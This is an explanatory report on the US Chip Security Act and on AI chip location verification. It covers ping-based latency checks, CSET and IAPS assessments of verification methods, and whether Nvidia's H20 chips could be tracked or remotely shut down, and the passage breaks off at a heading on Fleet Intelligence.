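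Rehman also calculates that improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment, with two years for the study and two more for the rule. Rehman assumes that chip industry lobbying led to the longer deadlines. Commerce could move faster than the deadlines require.

### What happened to the kill switch

The July 2025 draft stated that nothing in the bill directed Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would shut a chip down remotely, and geofencing would make it work only inside a permitted area. The draft also did not direct Commerce to require location hardware, and its edits appear to remove workload verification and the modification of illicitly acquired chips from the list of study topics.

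Sixteen days before the summons, at least some people in the House were trying to rule out the feature that the CAC would soon warn about. But this was in a working draft that Chinese officials may never have seen, and the bill formally introduced in both chambers still contained the original study.

Under the clause, Commerce could not cite the Chip Security Act as authority to demand a kill switch. But the clause does not forbid Nvidia to build one or prevent the government from seeking one under another law, so it would not reassure a foreign customer who feared a secret arrangement between Nvidia and American intelligence agencies.

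Huizenga kept the clause when he proposed adding the bill to the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill. His 28 June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is more detailed than the earlier versions. Commerce would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft rules and a year to make them final. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The amendment limits the requirement to data-centre products and excludes ordinary central processors and network switches. It also adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" to the listed classes, a phrase broad enough that Commerce might be able to apply it to a chip like the H20.

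Several provisions would let Commerce require less. The main requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with the department's recommendations, so a report that favoured audits could lead to a rule that required little else. The final rule "may" include a duty to report failed checks, which the March text made compulsory. Commerce could also waive any requirement, but only after finding that it unduly burdened US competitiveness, that it was inconsistent with national security and that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

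The amendment would require Commerce to explain how the rules could work in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and to allow for flexible approaches there. China has such laws, and the CAC enforces them. The amendment doesn't specify what would happen if a government refused to allow either electronic checks or American auditors.

### The dispute over the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for US chipmakers, has questioned whether tracking is feasible and argued that a mandate would make foreign customers trust American companies less. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location function gives attackers something new to exploit, and that a flaw in it could compromise systems that depend on the chips, both in the United States and in allied countries.

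The objection that location checks aren't feasible was stronger in May 2025 than it is now. The original bill required them on every covered chip within six months, using methods not yet in wide commercial use. The later versions accept a physical inventory, which any competent data centre can produce. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that prototypes of ping-based checks already run on Nvidia chips, using the chips' existing security features. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster the requirements were technically doable, despite the industry's opposition.

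The security objection is harder to dismiss, and the original bill handled it badly. It required Commerce to analyse whether the secondary mechanisms might introduce new vulnerabilities, but required no such analysis for the location check, which would have come first. The July draft required Commerce to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risk in the later mechanisms, and added that the bill did not direct Commerce to require anything that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Huizenga's 2026 amendment changed this to "meaningfully undermine", which implies that some added risk may be acceptable. The amount of risk depends on the method. An audit adds no code to the chip, while a ping-based check needs software that answers outside messages.

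Supporters respond to concerns about foreign trust by arguing that location checks would let American companies sell more chips abroad. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without such checks, BIS can either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. The bill also anticipates larger and faster shipments to countries whose chips carry approved mechanisms. This could plausibly benefit a buyer in Malaysia, for example, who might otherwise get no chips, but it does little for a buyer in China, whose government may regard the location check itself as the threat.

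Both the original bill and the 2026 amendment would let Commerce verify a chip's ownership and location in whatever way it considers appropriate, and keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip. Commerce would not have to keep this record, though Rehman thinks it should. A foreign government's objection to an American register of its country's computing power would therefore have a basis in the text. Supporters say that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are, and that the system would not enable government surveillance. That is a fair description of the routine checks, but it leaves out Commerce's other powers.

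The chipmakers want to protect their foreign sales, while some of the bill's supporters sell tracking technology and would gain customers from a mandate. Another supporter, the advocacy group FDD Action, told members before the March vote that the bill would require manufacturers to adopt "technical security measures" (*Action Alert*, 2026). This made the bill sound more dependent on technology than the committee's list of options required it to be.

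### From the committee to the defence bill

PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* lists only three senators who had joined Cotton as cosponsors by the end of July 2025, when the CAC cited the bill. Seven more had joined by the end of February 2026, including the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republicans Jim Banks and Josh Hawley. In late August, a month after the summons, Huizenga proposed a House amendment (2025) that kept the location requirement and the one-year deadline.

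The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill supported the AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry comments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, said the bill would advance the plan "by implementing location verification".

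The Congressional Budget Office estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to finish the regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. It put the cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is a small team for chips spread across many countries, so companies would probably do most of the checking.

Supporters turned to the NDAA, the defence bill that Congress passes every year, because a unanimous committee vote doesn't guarantee floor time in either chamber. In July 2026 Senate negotiators put the Chip Security Act in the manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of the bill. *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that the administration had not publicly given its view, and that Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the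 defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

The package included two other bills, neither of which is mainly about tracking:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and press allied countries to do the same.

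Beijing objected to the package as a whole within days of the Senate move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It is difficult to tell from Chinese protests how much Beijing cares about location checks, because the package also includes an outright ban on Blackwell chips, which would be a much larger loss.

Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions in the 2027 defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied with White House support to strip another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defence bill. The 2027 bill still advanced, and by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National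 Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

In November 2026, lawmakers and advocates said news reports of a relationship between Jensen Huang and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent had made chip legislation more likely to pass, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support mattered because the Senate had sent the Chip Security Act to his committee. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to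 include all three bills.

Huang testified before Scott's committee the same day and acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Warren said that any chip leaving the United States should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Her proposal is closer to the May 2025 bill than to the later drafts, which would let Commerce accept an audit instead.

The defence bill also makes a veto less likely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump wants the military spending and so would have to sign almost anything attached to it. As the negotiators were settling their differences, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures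 would pass at up to 65%.

As of 5 December 2026, negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill, although Bloomberg had reported that it could come within days. Faisal describes the chip-security provision as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests the audit option had survived. It was not yet public whether companies would have to report failed checks, how Commerce could waive the rules, or whether the bill still included the clause on kill switches.

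## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

The ping-based checks in later versions of the Chip Security Act rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server's message within a few milliseconds (thousandths of a second), it must be within a few hundred kilometres of that server. A fast reply can rule out most of the world but can't show which building the chip is in.

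### Timing a reply

The check uses a "landmark", which is a trusted server at a known location, and has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a fresh challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key held in its hardware and sends the signature back.
3. The server confirms, from the manufacturer's records, that the signature came from that particular chip.
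4. The server times the reply and calculates the greatest distance the messages could have covered.

The challenge has to be new each time so that nobody can reuse an earlier reply. The signature stops an owner from using a different computer, closer to the server, to answer for the chip. The server should have to prove its identity too, because otherwise any stranger could use the system to find chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also covers this need.

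The calculation is:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the messages travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

Suppose a company says its chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the chip answers a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds. With no allowance for processing time, the limit is:

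200 km per ms × 3 ms ÷ 2 = 300 km

A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and more than 17 even at the full speed of light. The chip is therefore not in Shenzhen. But the reply doesn't prove it is in Johor, because the 300 km circle also includes Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam, and reaches almost to Kuala Lumpur.

Each millisecond of processing time lowers the maximum distance by 100 km. If the chip needed exactly 1 millisecond to sign the challenge, the limit would fall from 300 km to 200 km. A careful operator would subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign, because subtracting more could make the circle too small to include the chip's real location.

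A slow reply proves much less. If the chip took 30 milliseconds to answer, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including Shenzhen, but it could also still be in Johor on a congested network. Delay depends on the route and the equipment as well as the distance. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an online exercise, measured delays from one spot in British Columbia in 2024 and found Amazon's cloud several times faster than Microsoft's. Networks can add delay but can't push a signal past the speed of light, so it makes sense to repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

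Several servers can narrow down the chip's location because it must lie inside all of their circles at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining delays this way, which is especially useful near a border with a restricted country. Suppose the chip that replied to Singapore in 30 milliseconds also replied to a server in Jakarta in 30 milliseconds. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 3,000 km of Jakarta. Shenzhen is about 3,300 km from Jakarta, so the second reply rules it out, which the first could not do.

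The servers also have to be close to where the chip is supposed to be. Tokyo is about 5,300 km from Singapore, so even a perfect reply from Johor to a Tokyo server would only place the chip within a circle that also includes Shenzhen.

### The CSET study

CSET's September 2026 study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assessed whether such a system would be worth building. They judged each method on verifiability (whether someone other than the owner can confirm the result), accuracy (whether the location is precise enough to be useful), security (whether the method resists cheating) and repeatability (whether the check can be run many times).

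In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team considered five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation included satellite positioning, pings and "topology" methods, which infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

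CSET estimates that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a Tech Times summary. A signal in fibre travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond, so a small unexplained delay is enough to ruin that precision. Pings can't reliably separate neighbouring data centres, or even show whether a chip is in Johor or across the strait in Singapore. They can still show whether it is in Malaysia or mainland China, the distinction that matters most for smuggling.

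CSET concluded that a location-checking system was feasible but that its cost would be "non-trivial". The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much pings and inspections would cost in each and how many diverted chips they would find. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. In its companion cost analysis, CSET therefore favours a ping system supported by a small number of inspections. This is strong evidence about which method finds chips more cheaply, but it doesn't show that either is worth the money. That depends on how many chips smugglers divert and how well they learn to evade the checks, and nobody knows either.

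IAPS estimates that a ping system would cost under $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. The annual range matches the assumptions Transformer reported, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. An earlier IAPS summary, from 2024, gave a lower estimate of less than $1 million for setup and several years of operation combined. Even the highest annual figure is under 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but it covers only the servers, and someone would still have to investigate the chips that failed the check.

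Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend letting each company responsible for chips choose its own method at first. After a testing period, BIS could either require the methods that had worked best or leave the choice open. The later versions of the Chip Security Act take a similar approach by offering a menu of options.

CSET proposes that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, keep track of where each chip should be and check its location, even after several resales. Otherwise, the company that diverted a chip could end up being the one responsible for reporting it. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Chip designers, for example, profit from sales that a failed check might stop.

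CSET says location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra costs might deter some smugglers, but it was impossible to know how many. He also said that no enforcement system could prevent smuggling completely, and the realistic aim was to find and disrupt large smuggling rings.

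### How the other methods compare

IAPS also compared verification methods in September 2026, and disagreed with CSET about one of them.

| Method | Does it meet CSET's criteria? | Effectiveness, as rated by IAPS | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based checks | Yes | High | They work only when the chip is installed and online |
| Physical inspections | Yes | High | They need many staff, and owners can stage what inspectors see |
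| Mail-in inspections | No | High | An owner may send a different chip or a replica |
| Video inspections | No | Medium | The video may be staged or synthetic |
| Inventory reports and export documents | No, for inventory tools | Low, for export documents | The owner or seller supplies the information |
| Satellite positioning | No | Not rated | Signals are weak indoors and possible to fake |
| Network topology | No | Not rated | It depends on network information that can mislead |

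Outdoors, satellite positioning is far more precise than pings. But AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. False signals can also make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists protection against them as an unsolved problem. IAPS's 2024 paper concluded that delay-based checks are less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify.

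Most internet services locate a device by its internet address or, if it is handheld, its satellite coordinates, according to a primer on internet geolocation by Abdou, a computer scientist. Ordinary services mostly accept the information a device sends without checking it, which is adequate for a weather forecast but not for catching smugglers.

Inventory reports have the same problem. They are cheap and can cover every chip a company owns, but a spreadsheet that lists 2,000 chips in Johor is only as reliable as the person who filled it in. Reports are still useful as a record of where chips should be. Without one, an inspector who found 1,500 chips would not know that 500 were missing.

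Physical inspection can be more conclusive, but inspectors can be deceived. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers staged replicas, and IAPS notes that one defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm. IAPS recommends that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet and test whether the equipment works. Inspectors could also have a powered-on chip sign a challenge on the spot, which a sticker can't do. But inspectors who visit only declared sites will miss undeclared ones. IAPS compares this to nuclear inspections in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on checking facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme.

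The two groups disagree about mail-in checks. IAPS suggests that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. It argues that removing a few chips would not be much of a burden, because operators of one US fleet of 1,056 GPUs already replaced about 0.45% a year. CSET rejects mail-in inspections on security grounds, and IAPS itself warns that embassy staff would need training to spot swapped serial numbers and replicas. CSET's caution seems justified unless the embassy can also power up the chip and check its key. Mail-in checks are also hard to imagine in China, where companies would have to hand over chips from working servers to American diplomats.

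### Weaknesses of the timing method

A chip can't respond to a ping while it is packed in a crate. IAPS says the method gives little visibility between export and installation, so it can't detect a diversion while it is happening. In the Super Micro case, a ping system would have shown only that the chips never came online where they should have.

A chip's failure to answer a location check is hard to interpret, because the chip may be broken, smuggled, or in a data centre that is deliberately disconnected from the internet. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund says on-site audits could cover disconnected data centres. Elsewhere, one chip failing to answer means little, but if several thousand stopped answering in the same week, that would be a good reason to send an inspector.

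The system also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by the small physical differences between chips, and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but a national system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips. IAPS adds that attackers could interfere with the network or take over the servers. It recommends a denser network near high-risk countries and a register of where each chip belongs.

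IAPS argues that a location check can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is reasonable for commercial smugglers, because defeating a cryptographic check takes much rarer skills than moving serial-number stickers. It is less reassuring against a government that badly wants the chips. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

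More precise timing would not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips would all pass the location test. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means something only in context, which is right about rented chips. Its other objection, that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, matters less, because detecting smuggling doesn't require continuous tracking. Weekly checks give investigators most of what they want.

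Estimates differ on how soon the method could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated ping-based tracking as highly feasible but allowed two to four years for it, while IAPS thinks about one year is enough. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "untested", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips to prove where the chips are using its Fleet Intelligence software. But "untested" is still fair, since nobody has published results from a large system facing determined smugglers.

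### What the operator learns

A ping does not need to include any of the data the chip is processing, and Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that the method would not reveal that data or the chip's exact location. The operator would learn which chip answered, when it did so and the farthest it could be from each server. The operator would normally also see an internet address, which may identify the company or the data centre.

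One such reply is not very sensitive, but a long record of them could be. Someone with regular replies from every Nvidia chip in a country could estimate how much computing power the country had, which companies owned it and when new clusters came online. American intelligence agencies would value that information about China, and collecting it would require no backdoor. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* raises the related question of how designers can prevent secure areas inside processors from being misused for unnecessarily broad surveillance.

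IAPS rates delay-based checks "not invasive", its lowest category for the access a method requires. That makes sense for a data-centre manager, who would not have to let anyone into the building. A security regulator may consider the checks more invasive than an inspection, because the software stays in place after an inspector would have left.

AI Frontiers discusses a comparison between location checks and the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have held copies of the keys so that agencies could decrypt people's communications. A location check doesn't let anyone read what a chip is processing, so the comparison exaggerates the intrusion. But it is fair to point out that foreign buyers have seen Washington ask for special access to commercial hardware before.

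### Does a location check allow a shutdown?

The timing method cannot disable a chip. The server sends the chip a random number and receives a signature back, and a chip that fails the test keeps working as before.

A designer would have to add a shutdown function separately. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a chip that determines its own location and restricts its operation in places under export controls. Such a chip would need code to limit its performance and rules for when to do so.

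IAPS expects manufacturers to add location checks through a firmware update, and whoever can write and approve firmware could in principle add a shutdown function the same way. But manufacturers already have this power over any chip whose firmware they update, so a Chinese official worried about malicious updates would have the same reason to worry if Congress dropped the Chip Security Act.

A failed check can also hurt a chip's owner even if the chip keeps working. BIS could refuse the owner further licences, and the manufacturer could stop supporting the owner's machines. For a company that depends on a steady supply of new chips, these consequences might be a more realistic threat than a remote shutdown.

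### What better design can and can't answer

Designers can limit how much a location check reveals. In 2025 CNAS recommended software that would let owners prove only that their chips were not in China. The operator could also delete the timings and internet addresses and keep only the yes or no answer. This would help a company in Malaysia that is willing to show it has not resold its chips but doesn't want a foreign government to map its data centres.

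Who starts the check also matters. In one version IAPS describes, BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to have their chips contact the nearest server. Owners could block outside messages to the chips at all other times, which would give attackers less to exploit. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says companies would hold the location data and the government would have no live feed, though Commerce could keep its own register.

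If the manufacturer published the location software's code, an owner's engineers could read it, confirm that the copy on their machines matched, and watch what it sent. They could then establish that the program reported only a signature, but not that the closed firmware running underneath it or the chip's circuits did nothing else. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that software experts have said Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its products' security, but Chinese officials would have to take that on trust unless they could inspect the whole system.

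A third-party operator would keep the data away from Nvidia and, in ordinary circumstances, from the US government. CSET's version would reassure Americans who think chipmakers shouldn't police their own customers. It would reassure Beijing less, because the operator would need certification from BIS, the agency that enforces the export controls. An operator outside American jurisdiction might be more acceptable to China, but BIS would have less reason to trust its results.

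The promise of no shutdown function is the hardest to check. CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the bill's clause on them contains no such promise. Independent engineers could examine the location software for any command that limits the chip. That would not satisfy someone who believes an intelligence agency has secretly altered the hardware, since the agency would not follow the published design.

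American regulators would gain little from applying any of these safeguards to H20s licensed for China, because those chips are supposed to be there. The Chinese government could also block the messages at the border or forbid companies to answer them.

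## Can Nvidia's chips already be tracked or shut down remotely?

Nvidia can estimate where a data-centre GPU is if the owner installs monitoring software that the company announced in December 2025, about four months after the summons. Nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia or anyone else can secretly locate an H20 or shut one down remotely.

### What Nvidia denied

On the evening of the summons, Nvidia said its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, published an Nvidia blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and also denied that they contain spyware.

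The July statement covered hidden access and control but not location. A chip that only reported its location would arguably give nobody access to it, so the statement did not clearly rule out tracking. Reber's denial of spyware mostly closes this gap, because secretly reporting a chip's location would be a form of spying. But Nvidia did not explicitly deny having "hardware tracking technology" until December, when it announced the monitoring software. That denial still did not rule out tracking by software.

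Nvidia did not claim that its chips were free of vulnerabilities. Reber treated these as flaws that every company has to find and fix, citing Spectre and Meltdown, which affected ordinary computer processors. Nvidia also can't rule out problems it doesn't know about, such as the secret tampering by intelligence agencies that Zhou Hongyi described.

Reber was writing for Washington at least as much as for Beijing. He began with the "pundits and policymakers" who wanted to require kill switches, before mentioning that some people suspected the chips already had them. His main historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US promoted in the 1990s. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* also concludes that he chose this example for an American audience.

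The Clipper Chip's failure only partly supports Reber's argument that backdoors are a gift to hackers. According to CPO Magazine, a 1994 research paper showed that the chip protected the government's access with a check only 16 bits long. A 16-bit check has 65,536 possible values, so a user could try values until one passed, then send encrypted messages that the government could not open. This flaw mainly helped users escape surveillance, so it is better evidence that a mandatory control can fail.

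CPO Magazine also describes a case that fits Reber's warning better. Documents leaked in 2013 pointed to a backdoor in Dual EC, a random-number generator designed by the US National Security Agency. The security company RSA had accepted a $10 million contract to put Dual EC into some of its products, though it denied knowing about the flaw. In 2015 investigators learned that hackers, possibly backed by China, had taken over the backdoor and turned it into a spying tool. The magazine says the firewalls involved were RSA's, but Juniper Networks made them. The case also undermines Reber's claim that until recently everyone agreed companies should fix vulnerabilities rather than create them.

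Reber distinguished between controls wired into a chip and optional software. He argued that a phone's owner decides whether to turn on "find my phone" or remote wiping, whereas a kill switch in a chip would be outside the user's control. He compared the kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He wrote that Nvidia supports software for diagnostics, monitoring and updates that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". He did not discuss software that a customer knows about but has to install to do business with Nvidia.

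### What the chip contains

To locate or disable an H20 remotely, someone would need code that can act on the chip and a way to communicate with it. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have several features that could help with the code, but the GPUs have no internet connection of their own.

Nvidia signs the chip's firmware with a private key, and the chip loads only firmware with a valid signature. This stops intruders from installing altered firmware, but it also stops owners from replacing Nvidia's code with code they have written or inspected.

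Recent data-centre GPUs also hold a secret key, unique to each chip, that makes attestation possible. The chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with this key. A checking service then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones. Nvidia describes such a service in a technical post from May 2026, which calls the lists "Reference Integrity Manifests".

A match shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia released. It doesn't show what the firmware does, so it would not reassure a Chinese official who distrusts Nvidia itself. It also doesn't show where the chip is.

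Zhou was right that the driver is an easier place to hide a tracker, because it has extensive privileges on the host computer and can use that computer's network connection. Nvidia could also use drivers and firmware to restrict what a chip does, as it did in 2021 with the RTX 3060. This gaming card detected a common kind of cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved the mining speed. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit in some configurations. The restriction, which Nvidia had announced in advance, did not let the company switch off a particular card remotely, but it shows that Nvidia can make a chip behave differently depending on how its owner uses it.

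An H20 has no modem, antenna or network socket. It sits in a server and exchanges data with the host and with other GPUs. In a comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier (2025)), a reader named David Leppik asked how a shutdown command would reach a GPU that sits inside a computer and doesn't handle its networking. His comment isn't a laboratory finding, but it agrees with how data centres work.

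One possible answer to Leppik's question is Nvidia's network cards, which many AI servers contain because GPUs need very fast connections. The cards run Nvidia's firmware, and a GPU can exchange data with them without going through the server's main processor. A Chinese investigator would therefore have to examine the whole server, not just the H20. Any message would still have to pass through the owner's network equipment to reach the internet.

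### How much an isolated data centre changes

A chip that reported its location would have to send messages out of the building. An operator who records outgoing traffic could see connections to unfamiliar addresses, even if the messages were encrypted. Chinese companies had been running H20s for over a year by the time of the summons, and none has published evidence of such traffic. This counts against routine tracking, but less so against a shutdown function, which could send nothing for years before receiving a single command.

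A chip in a data centre with no outside connection can't send out any data or receive a remote command. Clive Robinson, another of Schneier's readers, expected military users to isolate their machines this way, so he doubted that tracking or remote shutdown would stop the military uses that worry American lawmakers. Commercial data centres are harder to isolate because most serve customers over the internet.

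Some ways of disabling a chip would still work in an isolated data centre. A designer could make the chip require an authorisation that someone has to renew regularly, which was one possible form of Foster's plan. Robinson said such a system would be "as obvious as a punch on the nose", and he is probably right, because every H20 in an isolated data centre would have stopped working and the owners would have noticed. A timer set for a distant date would be much harder to detect, as would a trigger hidden in a driver update that staff copied onto the isolated machines.

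| | The owner installs tracking software | Connected data centre, but the owner has not agreed | Isolated data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the chip | Possible, roughly | Needs hidden code, and its messages have to leave the owner's network | Not possible over the network |
| Disabling it on command | Possible only if the software includes that function | Needs hidden code, and a command has to reach it | Not possible, though someone could have planted a timer or trigger beforehand |

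Stopping an H20 might not require a secret function in the chip. Servers normally have a small management controller that lets administrators turn the machine off over a network. Only the owner should have access, but an intruder who took over the controller could shut down every GPU in the server. One of Schneier's commenters mentioned Absolute Persistence, a commercial security product that its maker says is in the firmware of over 600 million devices and survives attempts to remove it. Leppik replied that such tools manage a whole computer, that GPUs typically don't have them, and that one would not work normally in a server farm that blocked remote connections.

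### Published flaws in Nvidia's software

Nvidia's software has had serious vulnerabilities. About two weeks before the summons, the security company Wiz disclosed one in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets programs running in isolated packages called containers use a GPU. On a shared server, a customer could have used the flaw to break out of a container and take control of the machine. In early August, Wiz described several flaws in Triton, Nvidia's software for running AI models. An outsider could combine them to take over an unpatched server without a password.

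An attacker with that much control could steal data or stop the GPUs from working. In a loose sense, hackers could already have shut down some Nvidia systems remotely, as they can with many other badly maintained computers. Both problems were in software on the host, not in the chip, so owners could protect themselves by installing the fixes Nvidia released, which they could not do if the weakness were in the circuits.

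There is no evidence that anyone planted these flaws. If a manufacturer acknowledges and repairs a flaw once somebody reports it, that usually suggests an ordinary vulnerability, although a company could do the same with an exposed backdoor to avoid embarrassment. The CAC could have cited such flaws as a good reason to ask Nvidia about vulnerabilities, but they would not have supported its claims about tracking and remote shutdown.

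### What outside experts could establish

Few independent experts commented specifically on the H20. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said he was "skeptical" that Nvidia had deliberately built in a backdoor, because the CAC had given so little detail. Leppik wondered why the regulator had cited AI experts rather than cybersecurity experts. CPO Magazine found no publicly available evidence for the accusation. All were judging the CAC's announcement, and none had tested an H20. By early December 2026, no independent laboratory was known to have published a full examination of the chip.

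If researchers managed to shut down an H20 through a backdoor, other laboratories could repeat the experiment and confirm it. A test that finds nothing proves much less. Suppose a hidden function responded only to one particular 128-bit number. An investigator who could try a billion numbers a second would need:

2¹²⁸ ÷ 10⁹ per second ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁹ seconds ≈ 10²² years

That is far longer than the age of the universe, so investigators look for the code or circuit that checks the number. This is also difficult. The H20 uses a cut-down version of the H100's silicon, which has about 80 billion transistors, and a hidden circuit might use only a few thousand.

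Another of Schneier's commenters suggested grinding down some H20s layer by layer and comparing them with chips known to be clean. That could reveal whether someone had altered a particular shipment, but not whether Nvidia had put a backdoor in every H20, because nobody outside the company would have a clean one for comparison. Grinding also destroys the chip, so investigators can't examine the ones that go into use. A later firmware version could also add a function that wasn't there during the test.

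Inspectors could check for a backdoor much more thoroughly if they had Nvidia's source code and circuit designs, but they would have to confirm that the chips on sale matched the files. The lack of findings so far makes a crude backdoor unlikely, especially one that sends regular messages, but it is weaker evidence against a well-hidden one. The same uncertainty applies to almost any complex chip, including those China buys from other foreign suppliers, so it isn't a reason to suspect the H20 in particular.

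### Trackers in the boxes

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Its sources said the authorities chose shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China. People in the server trade described trackers in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, according to Reuters, there were also trackers inside the servers.

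The trackers were separate devices with their own power and radio. They would work in a shipment of any goods, and anyone who found one could remove it without affecting the chips. They can't identify a GPU, read its data or turn it off. The report therefore does not support the claim that Nvidia's chips have a tracking function, and it does not contradict Nvidia's denials, which were about its own products.

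The Reuters report gives foreign buyers a reason to worry about deliveries, because someone who can open a server to hide a tracker could also install something more harmful. A buyer in China could reasonably want to inspect American hardware on arrival, although the shipments Reuters described were under investigation and were not ordinary licensed sales.

The US government's use of hidden trackers is weaker evidence than it seems that the chips can't already report their own location. Investigators want to know a shipment's route because it can lead them to the smugglers, and a GPU in a crate couldn't report that route even if Nvidia had built in a tracker.

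### Fleet Intelligence

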